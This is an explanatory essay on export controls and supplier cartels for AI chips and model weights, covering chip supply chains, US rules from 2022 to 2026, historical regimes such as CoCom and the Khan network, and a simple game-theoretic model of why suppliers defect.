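# Export Controls and Supplier Cartels for AI Chips and Model Weights

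## What is controlled and who supplies it

Export controls on artificial intelligence are laws that let a government decide who abroad may receive advanced AI chips, the machines that make them, and trained AI models. The basic instrument is the export licence, a government permission to send a listed item to a given recipient in another country. A supplier cartel is a group of supplying states or firms that agree to withhold or ration a good, in this case to deny it to certain buyers rather than to raise its price. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which govern dual-use goods, software and technology, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. BIS has restricted exports of AI chips to China since October 2022.

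Withholding a good does little if the buyer can get it elsewhere. Buyers of AI chips mostly can't, because several production steps each depend on one to three leading firms, and those firms are based in the United States or in places friendly to it.

### The chip and its makers

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that performs huge numbers of simple arithmetic operations at once. Training and running an AI model consist mostly of these operations. Nvidia's H100 cost about $34,000 when it was released in 2022, and a single chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power.

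A single chip is of little use to a leading developer, so companies connect thousands of them in data centres. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites an estimate that about 40% of the growth in computing used for training comes from using more chips, about 33% from longer training runs and about 27% from better chips. A state that wants to ration computing therefore has to track the number of chips as well as their quality. Analysts count in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates these by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The rates come from specification sheets, and real performance can differ.

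AI chip production starts with the companies that design the chips. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold roughly half of all AI chips and over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity. Google was second with its TPUs, which it develops with the American firm Broadcom. Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei had smaller shares. The ranking can change quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page puts Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at about 800,000 chips, or 2 million H100-equivalents, twice the computing power of the previous quarter.

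Most chip designers own no factory and send their designs to a foundry, which for nearly all of them is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, including smartphone chips, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. TSMC now also makes chips in Arizona and plans five more plants there, but a new plant takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer.

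TSMC makes the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory sits beside it on the finished chip, in stacks of memory dies that supply data to the logic die fast enough to keep it running. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of this memory. CNAS notes that the memory business had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s, and that repeated booms and busts drove many companies into bankruptcy. TSMC then joins logic and memory in a step called advanced packaging. Nearly every major AI chip uses TSMC's own process for this step.

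Chip factories depend on toolmakers further up the supply chain. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. Other firms, such as Tokyo Electron in Japan, sell other tools the factories need. Some of these suppliers could lose substantial revenue from controls. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

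After packaging, the supply chain includes many more companies. Server builders mount the chips in machines with ordinary processors, networking and cooling, and distributors resell the machines. This stage has no chokepoint like TSMC or ASML, and a seller may know the next buyer but not the one after. Ownership is then concentrated among the cloud companies, which run data centres and rent out computing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that Google alone owned about 25%. All but Meta rent some of their computing power to others.

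China's share is less certain. The same estimate gives Chinese companies just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and capacity they rent abroad. Epoch AI later estimated from customs records and domestic production figures that about 10% of the computing power since 2022 ended up in China and 72% in the United States. The two estimates use different methods, so the difference between 5% and 10% isn't evidence that China's share grew.

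Huawei matters more to the question of control than its share suggests, because it shows what a cut-off buyer does. US rules barred it from using TSMC, so its Ascend chips now come from a separate manufacturing chain. This substitute supply is small. Ascend chips made up roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei also has to keep up with a market in which the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. At that rate, the last two years' shipments make up most of the world's stock, so a buyer shut out of new supply falls behind fast even if it keeps every chip it ever bought.

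### Model weights

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and the model's code can run the model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at eight bits each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

Controlling model weights is very different from controlling chips because weights can be copied. Each chip needs production capacity at a TSMC plant and passes through ports and warehouses, and a smuggler has to obtain every one separately. Copying a file of weights costs almost nothing, and because the original stays where it was, the owner may never notice the theft. A control that stops nine chips in ten denies the buyer most of what it wanted, but a control that stops nine in ten attempts to copy a set of weights has failed, because one copy is enough.

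Leaked chips lose much of their value for training the best models within a few years, so the buyer has to come back for more. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading AI chip and the last frontier model that a developer trained on it. A leaked model also ages, but nobody can recall it, and its holder needs nothing further from the developer. The holder does need chips to run it, so chip controls also limit what someone can do with stolen weights.

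US export rules have long covered software and technology as well as goods, and in December 2024 BIS clarified that a software licence key falls under the same controls as the software it unlocks. BIS first listed the weights of advanced models in January 2025 and removed them in November 2026, as recorded in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight.

### One shipment from factory to data centre

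Suppose a Malaysian data-centre company orders a rack of Nvidia servers in December 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips as US controls on China tightened.

TSMC makes the dies in Taiwan, the memory comes from South Korea, and a builder in Taiwan assembles the servers. The hardware may never enter the United States, but the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claims authority over it through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods that foreign factories make with US technology, software or tools. The rule covers only particular combinations of item, destination, end user and end use, according to the background section of BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

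When the servers go from Taiwan to Malaysia, US law treats the shipment as a re-export, which means it goes from one foreign country to another. Whether it needs a licence depends first on the destination and on who owns the buyer. Until November 2026, the licence requirement covered shipments to about 40 countries, and shipments anywhere in the world to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another member of Country Group D:5, as Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) sets out. Country Group D:5 is the US list of arms-embargoed countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists Iran, North Korea and Belarus among its members. Malaysia was not one of the 40, but shipments there now need a licence unless the recipient belongs to an American company and the parties meet certain reporting duties.

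An end-use control makes the need for a licence depend on what a good will be used for or who will use it, not only on where it is going. Under the November 2026 rule, a seller needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that a data centre will supply a large volume of computing to a Chinese company, even if the data centre is in Norway. The seller cannot avoid this requirement by deliberately staying ignorant. If the data centre refuses to give details of its customers, the seller must resolve that red flag before shipping, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

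The owner's duties continue after the servers arrive. If the owner sells half of them to another company in Kuala Lumpur, that is an in-country transfer, which can need its own licence. If the owner sends them on to Shenzhen, or was always a front for a buyer there, that is diversion, the movement of a controlled good from its declared recipient to one who could not lawfully receive it. If the owner keeps the servers in place but rents them over the network to a Chinese firm, lawyers call this remote access. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that supplying computing capacity was not subject to its regulations. Since November 2026, the owner has needed permission once the volume is large enough.

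### The US measures, October 2022 to December 2026

BIS issued the rules in this list. Congress had not yet passed the bills at its end.

- 7 October 2022: licences for advanced chips, computers that contain them and certain chipmaking tools bound for China.
- 17 October 2023: two rules, one on chipmaking tools and one on chips, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which redraws the chip limits and adds countries.
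- 2 December 2024: controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools. *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024) counts 140 additions to the Entity List, the foreign parties to whom exports need a licence that is usually refused.
- 15 January 2025: the AI Diffusion Rule, with a worldwide licence duty for advanced chips and a control on model weights.
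- 16 January 2025: checks that foundries and packaging firms must make on their customers, in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).
- April 2025: extension of the controls to the H20, Nvidia's chip for the Chinese market, with a partial loosening later that year.
- May 2025: announcement that BIS will rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and not enforce it.
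- 30 September 2025: the Affiliates Rule, which extends controls on listed parties to their affiliates. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) soon suspended it, with 9 November 2026 as the end date.
- 15 January 2026: case-by-case review, in place of a presumption of denial, for certain chips to China and Macau, in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).
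- 19 November 2026: Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which covers rented computing, adds five licence countries and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.
- Pending, AI Overwatch Act: a bar of at least 18 months on sales of chips of the class of Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern, with provisions on remote access.
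- Pending, Chip Security Act: a duty on the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
- Pending, Match Act: further limits on chipmaking tools for China, after a period of negotiation with allies.

*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that the three bills were added to the annual defence bill in July 2026. According to Eastland's unnamed sources, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed to stay in it on 3 December. The three bills seem likely to pass because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. This is not certain, because Nvidia, with White House backing, got a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from the previous year's defence bill.

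### What the controls are for

Denying advanced chips to China's military is the first reason given in the official texts. The 2024 rule restates the case for the original controls, which is that these chips could help China modernise its armed forces, improve the calculations behind weapons design (weapons of mass destruction included) and run surveillance that violates human rights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) links civilian data centres to the army by citing Military-Civil Fusion, a Chinese national strategy to remove barriers between commercial research and the defence industry. If that link is as strong as BIS believes, the army can use chips sold to a Chinese internet company, and a ban on military buyers alone would be pointless. If it is weak, the broad ban costs sellers a lot for a small military effect. BIS takes a position between the two, since its November 2026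 rule exempts the commercial recommender systems of online shops and social media on the ground that they don't pose the same threat.

Preserving a lead in AI is a wider aim that officials state less plainly. The November rule, in which "Super Intelligence" replaces "artificial intelligence" under an executive order, is meant to stop companies from countries of concern from using US chips to train advanced models, whether or not they have military customers. CNAS openly makes the competitive argument that chips are scarce, so each one that goes to China leaves one fewer for American and allied firms. A good example is from March 2026, when sales of Nvidia's H200 to China stalled and Nvidia moved its TSMC capacity to newer chips that American companies had already ordered. But the argument holds only while the shortage lasts. TSMC's chief executive expected supply to catch up with demand in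 2027, while the head of SK Hynix thought the memory shortage could run to 2030.

Preventing misuse concerns a different set of people. BIS warned in 2024 that AI could make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, says the AI Diffusion Rule aimed to keep advanced AI from "malicious actors". Such actors could be anywhere, which partly explains why the rule covered the whole world and included model weights. The controls that replaced it are poorly suited to this aim. A criminal group needs far fewer chips to run a stolen model than a company needs to train one, but rented computing requires a licence only at large volumes and only for customers tied to the listed countries.

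## What earlier supplier groups achieved and where they leaked

Western governments have jointly withheld technology from rivals since 1949, when the United States and its allies founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). CoCom restricted sales of strategic goods to Communist countries until 1994. The Nuclear Suppliers Group was formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. The Australia Group has coordinated controls on materials for chemical weapons since 1985 and later added materials for biological weapons. The Missile Technology Control Regime has coordinated controls on missiles since 1987. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996, with looser rules and Russia as a member.

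The members of each group agree on a list of goods, and each government then writes the list into its own law and issues the licences. No treaty requires this. The groups differ mainly in what a member must do when another member has already refused a buyer. In the table, CoCom's membership comes from a list in *Export Controls*, a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The other figures are for 2025.

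| Group | Members | Decision rule | Notice of refusals | No-undercut rule | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | 17 in 1990 | Unanimity, on the lists and on each exception | Automatic, since members judged requests together | In effect yes: one objection blocked a sale | National law only |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 48 | Consensus | Yes, for dual-use goods | Yes: consult the refusing member before selling | National law only |
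| Missile Technology Control Regime | 35 | Consensus | Yes | Yes: consult first | National law only |
| Australia Group | 42 states and the EU | Consensus | Yes | Yes: consult first | National law only |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 42 | Consensus | Yes | No: for sensitive goods, a member tells the others after it has licensed a sale that another refused | National law only |

### How CoCom worked

CoCom is the closest precedent for chip controls, because it controlled dual-use goods and targeted a large industrial rival. It was also the only one of the five whose members voted on individual sales. A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item to a Communist country applied through its own government, and officials from every member state considered the request at a weekly meeting in Paris. A single objection blocked the sale. A government could declare a "national interest exception" and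 sell anyway, but governments did so only about 12 times in 30 years, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study for Congress.

American aid held the group together at first. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion, while Western Europe's total trade with Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion. Under the Battle Act, the United States threatened to cut off aid to any country that shipped forbidden goods, but it never did. By 1955 Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was worth more than the aid. The embargo list also shrank, from 285 items in January 1952 to 149 in March 1976.

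CoCom outlived this leverage by almost four decades, although it had no legal force, partly because its members had their own reasons to keep it. The Office of Technology Assessment interviewed officials and businessmen in West Germany, France and Japan, and none questioned the need to keep military technology from the Soviet Union. Companies also watched their foreign competitors for cheating. But the interviews also revealed plenty of resentment. One French official said, "When the real interests of a country are concerned, CoCom doesn't matter." The interviews were few, and the office called its own account impressionistic.

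Much of the resentment was directed at the United States, which took too long to answer its allies' requests and was the only member to require its own licence when a foreign firm re-exported American goods. GAO's *Export Controls* (1979) reports that other governments saw this requirement as a sign of distrust in their controls, and most refused to help enforce it. The National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls* (1987) found that American companies and their foreign affiliates accounted for about 90% of re-export licence applications by value. Independent foreign firms either didn't know about the rule or ignored it.

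### Licensed and covert trade with the Soviet bloc

The licensed trade in embargoed goods was small but grew quickly. CoCom approved exceptions worth $11 million in 1967 and $214 million in 1977, with computers the largest item. It rejected only 12 of 1,380 requests in 1974 and 31 of 1,087 in 1977. The United States objected in 30 of those 31 cases, although it also filed close to half of all requests, since its companies led the world in computers. The low rejection rate doesn't show that CoCom was lax, because governments often kept awkward cases away from the committee and companies had little reason to apply when they expected a refusal.

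Much of what is known about the covert trade comes from a KGB officer, codenamed Farewell, who in 1981 gave French intelligence detailed documents on how Moscow chose, financed and collected Western technology. Those documents informed the Office of the Secretary of Defense's unsigned *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), which came out of a study directed by the CIA, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Allies Subsidize Soviet Buildup --Weinberger* (1985).

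The paper describes two programmes. In one, the Military-Industrial Commission, which ran Soviet weapons development, collected single machines, samples and documents for its designers to study and copy. Each year it listed its requirements, priced each one and assigned it to the KGB, military intelligence, the trade ministry or an allied spy service. In the late 1970s it set aside about half a billion roubles a year for this, or $1.4 billion in 1980 purchasing power. Between 1976 and 1980 the collectors fully met more than 3,500 requirements.

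The $1.4 billion budget was more than six times the value of all the exceptions that CoCom approved in 1977. The figures aren't directly comparable, since the exceptions were sales to every Communist country, not a budget. But they suggest that the Soviet Union was willing to spend far more on covert collection than it could buy under licence. Export licensing couldn't have controlled much of what the collectors obtained, though. About 90% of the roughly 100,000 documents they obtained each year were unclassified, and many came from conferences and public databases.

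The second programme is a better parallel to chip smuggling, because it supplied factories in bulk. From the early 1970s to the early 1980s, the Soviet Union acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment, some controlled and some not. In one year in the early 1970s, the illegal purchases included 99 diffusion furnaces and 30 crystal pullers. According to the 1985 paper, over 300 firms in more than 30 countries took part in diversion. One West German trader, Richard Mueller, had more than 75 companies at one time. In his best-known operation, in 1983, he tried to send seven American VAX computers to the Soviet Union through front companies in South Africa and West Germany. Swedish and West German officials seized much of the shipment, but some got through.

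Legal and illegal purchases were substitutes. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) describes a Soviet state committee that first tried to buy technology openly and passed the job to the intelligence services when that failed. For example, the Soviet Union legally bought hundreds of tons of electronics-grade silicon until the West restricted sales around 1980, then kept acquiring it through diversion. The quantity of smuggled goods is therefore a poor measure of how well a control works, because a tighter control can increase smuggling while reducing the total supply.

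The National Academies' panel cites intelligence estimates that the Soviets paid at least twice the market price for illegal dual-use goods. They met only about a third of their requirements in a given year, which the panel reads as a sign of delay. This is weak evidence, because the requirements were a wish list that grew by about 15% a year, and the unmet ones may have been too ambitious from the start. Another figure looks worse for the controls, since about 70% of what the Soviets targeted and obtained was under some form of export control in 1976–80, and the share was the same in 1981–85, when the rules were stricter. The panel concluded that controls slowed such a well-financed buyer and raised its costs but rarely stopped it.

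Whether the Soviet Union caught up is less clear. The 1985 paper puts the Western lead in microelectronics at 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s and 4 to 6 years a decade later, and attributes most of the change to the acquired equipment. *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, another chapter of the National Academies' 1987 report, found the Soviets 5 to 10 years behind in most dual-use technology and not closing the gap. The estimates cover different fields, so both could be right. The two sources also had different interests. The Pentagon published the first estimate while it was pressing for tighter controls, and the National Academies panel was weighing those controls against their cost to American industry.

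Copying may itself have kept the Soviets behind. Their engineers could reproduce Intel's 8080A processor, but copying a newer chip meant tracing hundreds of thousands of connections and then mastering its manufacturing process. The original was old by the time a copy was in production. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) reports that the United States led in 15 of 20 military technology areas in 1990, up from 13 in 1986.

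This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of export controls, because the Soviet economy could have fallen behind for many other reasons. GAO wrote in 1979 that nobody had determined whether controls were a major or minor cause of the American lead, and that perhaps nobody could. In 1985 the Defense Department tried to measure the effect using 79 rejected licence applications, and estimated that approving them would have saved the Soviets $0.5 billion to $1 billion a year. But it assumed that the Soviets never got the refused items another way, which the CIA's evidence contradicted.

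### The Toshiba and Kongsberg machines

In late 1983 and early 1984 the Soviet Union bought several nine-axis milling machines from Toshiba Machine of Japan, with computer controls from the Norwegian arms maker Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk. The machines let Soviet yards mass-produce quieter propellers, which made Soviet submarines and surface ships much harder to track. The National Academies' 1991 panel thought this was perhaps the most damaging illegal sale of the decade.

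*Technology Denial Regimes* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, compares a $17 million sale of machines with the $30 billion the Pentagon estimated it would cost to make up for the damage. It says the distance at which the US Navy could detect a Soviet submarine fell from about a hundred miles to five. I would not put much weight on the ratio of damage to sale price, nearly two thousand to one, because it attributes the whole change to the machines. The Soviets were also working on quieter submarines in other ways. The 1985 paper lists an acoustic spectrum analyser that their military intelligence had acquired for this purpose, and the spy John Walker was passing them US Navy secrets until his arrest in 1985.

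Even if we discount the case heavily, it shows that a few units can matter when the goods are machines that make other goods. The 1976 Bucy report, by a Pentagon advisory panel, called such machines keystone equipment. The National Academies' 1987 panel made the same distinction. It said that losing a few units of most products would have little military effect, but that a few pieces of keystone equipment could help a factory produce large quantities of other hardware.

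In most illegal sales of the period, the seller applied for a licence and lied about the machine or its destination. Toshiba Machine did the same, and the two companies needed no chain of front companies because the licensing office took the exporter's description on trust. Congress responded in 1988 with a law that barred companies convicted of such sales from the US market for two to five years. The ban was a far heavier threat than most national fines, and it gave foreign companies a reason to obey CoCom's rules even where their own governments were half-hearted about them.

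### The Khan network

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at very high speed to separate uranium-235, the isotope that a uranium bomb needs. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked with the technology in the Netherlands in the early 1970s and went home with designs and the names of suppliers. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) traces the technology's spread from the Netherlands to Pakistan and on to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

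Hardly any government would license the sale of an enrichment plant to these countries, so there was little licensed trade to compare with the secret trade. Pakistan bought parts instead. Many of its early purchases in Europe were legal, because the control lists of the time covered finished enrichment equipment but left out much of the ordinary hardware that goes into it. By the time suppliers lengthened the lists, Khan had people who could make or order the parts elsewhere, including at a factory in Malaysia, which was outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

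Libya spent years buying centrifuge parts from the network but had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme in December 2003, two months after Western agencies intercepted a shipload of components on its way there. Pakistan did build a bomb, but it had trained engineers and a government prepared to spend for decades.

Khan's operation is an example of what Ellis (2001) calls secondary proliferation in *Beyond Nonproliferation*, in which countries outside the main group of suppliers begin to sell. Ellis wrote about missiles and other weapons from Russia, China and North Korea, and found that the usual tools did little to stop this trade, though they sometimes slowed it or made it more expensive. A supplier group can do little about a seller that never joined. Some states stay out because they see such groups as clubs of the haves. *Limiting the proliferation of WMD means of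 delivery* (2022) likens this complaint about the Missile Technology Control Regime to a birth defect.

### Western chips in Russia since 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and more than thirty other countries stopped most chip exports to Russia. This coalition was larger than CoCom had ever been and included nearly every maker of advanced chips. The United States also applied its foreign direct product rule to the ban. Licences for military goods were nearly impossible to get, and almost everything that reached Russia was unlicensed.

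Investigators have repeatedly found Western chips in Russian missiles and drones. Most are cheap parts such as microcontrollers, memory and power regulators, which factories make by the million for cars, washing machines and industrial equipment. Traders in Hong Kong, mainland China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates buy them from distributors and resell them at a mark-up. The manufacturers often do not know where a part went, since it may have been resold several times.

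The leak is serious for Ukraine, but it is weaker evidence about AI chips than it may seem. A cruise missile needs dozens of components, many with substitutes, so a few suitcases can supply a production run. A leading AI developer needs thousands of one particular chip. The Russian case is more useful as a warning about distributors, because AI chips also pass through resellers, and the routes through Hong Kong and the Gulf already exist.

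### Do supply controls prevent or only delay?

The strongest scholarly argument against supply controls comes from the history of the centrifuge. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) studied centrifuge development in 20 countries. He found that 14 countries had developed centrifuges with few people and little equipment, as Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports, and that access to technology had stopped being a real constraint in the 1970s and 1980s. In the harshest version of the finding, given by MIT News, today's policies would not have stopped past centrifuge programmes.

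Kemp's explanation is that the basic centrifuge has changed little since the 1960s, while ordinary machine shops and engineering schools in developing countries have caught up with it. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), a blog post, quotes his comparison with the wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, which covered 44 acres and employed about 12,000 people. A centrifuge plant that could enrich uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million. Such a small plant is also very hard to detect. Kemp concludes that governments may have to turn from controlling technology to addressing why states want the bomb.

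I find this convincing about what a determined state can eventually do, but less so as proof that the controls achieved nothing. A history of countries that developed centrifuges leaves out any that were put off by the difficulty and never started. A working centrifuge is also still a long way from a bomb, and most of those 14 countries do not have a bomb.

The political scientist Lisa Koch argues that controls work by delaying and frustrating a programme. If a government has to build what it hoped to buy, the programme takes longer, costs more and fails more often. In the meantime, leaders change, allies apply pressure, and the money starts to look better spent elsewhere. Koch and Kemp disagree less than it appears, because Kemp asks whether a state could succeed without help and Koch asks what happens while it tries. They still disagree about how long the delay was and whether anything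 useful happened during it. Libya fits Koch's argument well, while Pakistan fits Kemp's conclusion but not his mechanism, since it began with foreign designs.

Eliza Gheorghe, who also works on nuclear politics, argues that technology spreads more easily when more suppliers compete for customers, because buyers can play them off against each other. Great powers can limit this spread, but they do so less effectively when they are rivals. If she is right, much of the past restraint came from market conditions rather than the supplier groups' rules. By the same logic, the temptation to defect from a group also depends on how many sellers there are.

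The evidence on missile controls is mixed. Pollack (2011), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, ranks export-control diplomacy and pressure on importers as the two most effective policies against the spread of missiles. But Daniel Salisbury notes that North Korea has made huge progress with ballistic missiles despite an embargo and one of the most extensive sanctions regimes in history. Both can be true if controls reduce the number of countries that buy missiles but do little to stop a government that will give up almost anything to get them.

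### What carries over to AI chips

The small number of chipmakers is the best reason to expect chip controls to do better than the older ones. The Soviet Union took technology from at least a dozen Western countries, and when one source closed it could often find another. Any competent machine shop could make Khan's parts, but a buyer of leading AI chips has to get them from a handful of companies or rebuild the whole production chain. Nothing in the centrifuge record suggests that rebuilding it would be cheap. Gheorghe's reasoning also implies that a market with so few sellers should be easier to restrain.

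High unit value also helps. A seller can afford to investigate the buyer of a server rack worth millions, which would make no sense for a box of microcontrollers. But high prices also make diversion profitable. If buyers will pay double, as the Soviets did, a middleman could clear tens of thousands of dollars on each chip.

The older cases also suggest treating finished chips and chipmaking tools differently. In the Toshiba case, several milling machines were enough to change Soviet propeller production permanently, so a control on equipment that production depends on has to stop nearly every unit. ASML's lithography machines are closer to this case than Nvidia's chips are. A control on finished AI chips can let some through and still hold down the total.

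Earlier export controls struggled with goods sold in large numbers to civilians. In the mid-1980s the American licensing system covered as much as half of all non-military manufactured exports. Some 90% of licence applications were for sales to friendly or neutral countries, and many concerned goods of little military importance. "We spend most of our time chasing after PCs," a US customs officer told the National Academies' panel. In 1990 CoCom stopped controlling most personal computers, which Taiwan and South Korea were by then making for any buyer. AI chips are also commercial goods sold mostly to buyers who raise no concern, and a licensing office can be so overloaded with harmless applications that it lets through the few that matter.

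The goods also change much faster now. CoCom revised its lists every three or four years, and a draft took months to pass through all the members. Nvidia brings out a new generation of chips about once a year. A performance limit that covers only the best chips when it is written will cover ordinary ones a few years later, unless officials keep updating it.

Delay also matters more when products are replaced quickly, so Kemp's argument is much weaker for AI chips. A centrifuge from the 1960s still enriches uranium, so a country that gets the technology twenty years late can still use it for that purpose, whereas a country that gets its AI chips five years late has hardware that the leading developers are already retiring. The delay lasts only as long as the leading companies keep improving their chips and the controls are updated to match. If chip progress slowed as much as centrifuge progress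 did, a cut-off buyer would have time to catch up.

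## Bringing the chip-supplying countries together

A supplier group can keep a good from a buyer only as long as every member that could supply it refuses to sell. Each member loses sales by refusing, and would earn the most by selling while the others refuse. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Countries that supply chips and chipmaking tools face this choice year after year, so each must also consider how the others would respond if it sold.

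### Why suppliers defect

Suppose two countries can both supply the same machine to a rival. In each period that both refuse, each gains s from keeping the machine from the rival. If one sells alone, it earns r in that period. The other then has no reason to refuse, so from the next period on both sell and each earns r/2. Each government values a gain in the next period at d times the same gain now, where a d of 0.9 means 90%.

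Refusing permanently is worth s/(1 − d), and defecting is worth r + d(r/2)/(1 − d). Refusal holds if it is worth at least as much as defecting.

With r = 10 and a discount factor of d = 0.9, a country that defects gets 10 now plus 45 later, or 55 in total. If refusing to sell yields s = 6 per period, it is worth 60, so neither country sells. If s is 5, refusing is worth 50, so both want to sell. A penalty of 5 for selling closes that gap. So does a side payment of 0.5 per period that stops when the recipient sells, because the full stream of payments is worth 5.

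The condition simplifies to s ≥ r(1 − d/2), which puts the break-even point at s = 5.5 in this example. A government that expects China to make its own machines soon will put less weight on the future, since there will be less left to protect or sell. At d = 0.8, the break-even point rises to s = 6.

Secrecy also makes defection more attractive. If the other country takes two periods to notice the sale, the seller earns r twice before the market is shared, and defecting is worth 59.5. If it takes three periods, defecting is worth about 63.6, and refusal fails even at s = 6. Members therefore have a practical reason to tell each other what they license.

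Real suppliers don't value denial equally. Suppose it is worth 9 a period to one country and 3 to the other. Refusing to sell is then worth 90 in total to the first country and 30 to the second, so the second would rather take the 55 from selling. The first country can close the gap of 25 by paying the second 2.5 a period, which still leaves the first with 65. It has to keep paying each period, because if the second country received the whole sum in advance, it could keep the money and sell anyway.

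A penalty of 25 would also stop the second country from selling, and the first would give up nothing. But the second country would be left with 30, compared with the 50 it would have had under open competition from the start, so it would comply while looking for a way out. Much of the argument between Washington and The Hague is about this difference.

The game assumes that the two countries sell substitutes, which is true of only part of the chip supply chain. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, so the Netherlands can cut off supply without being undercut by another country. American and Japanese companies compete to sell etching tools, which remove material from the silicon, and deposition tools, which add it. Suppliers most need an agreement on these tools. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, Chinese toolmakers already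 make them at or near the level that advanced chips require.

### The agreement on chipmaking tools

The Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China in 2019, under heavy American pressure. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) recounts that Chinese chipmakers turned to the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. They can make advanced chips on these machines, including Huawei's Ascend, by exposing each wafer several times, but this costs more and produces more defects.

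When the United States restricted its own toolmakers' sales to China in October 2022, their Japanese and Dutch competitors could still sell there. The three governments reached an agreement in January 2023 but never published it. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of equipment that July, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more capable DUV machines in September.

The agreement did not settle which government would control exports of the next models down, the 1970i and 1980i. In October 2023 the United States began restricting them on the ground that they contained American parts. Dutch members of parliament asked what this meant for the country's sovereignty, and ASML had to deal with two licensing offices. In September 2024 the Dutch government took over control of these exports and copied the American wording on lithography into its own rules, according to tportal's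 *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*. In effect, the Netherlands regained authority over the machines while keeping the restrictions Washington wanted. The trade minister, Reinette Klever, said she had made the decision for Dutch security.

The agreement still left a lot of trade and servicing open. IO+ puts Chinese purchases of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026 at more than $13 billion, and over 300 are now thought to be running in Chinese factories. US rules bar Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from maintaining tools in China's advanced chip factories, but ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron still do.

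These controls sit outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, where any member, including Russia, can block a new entry. Governments that agree on a control add similar entries to their own national lists instead. The Netherlands requires licences for DUV machines, and EU law lets a member state list extra goods on grounds of public security. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, therefore makes too strong a claim when it says that Japan and the Netherlands cannot control goods that Wassenaar does not. Each addition still takes time and needs domestic support.

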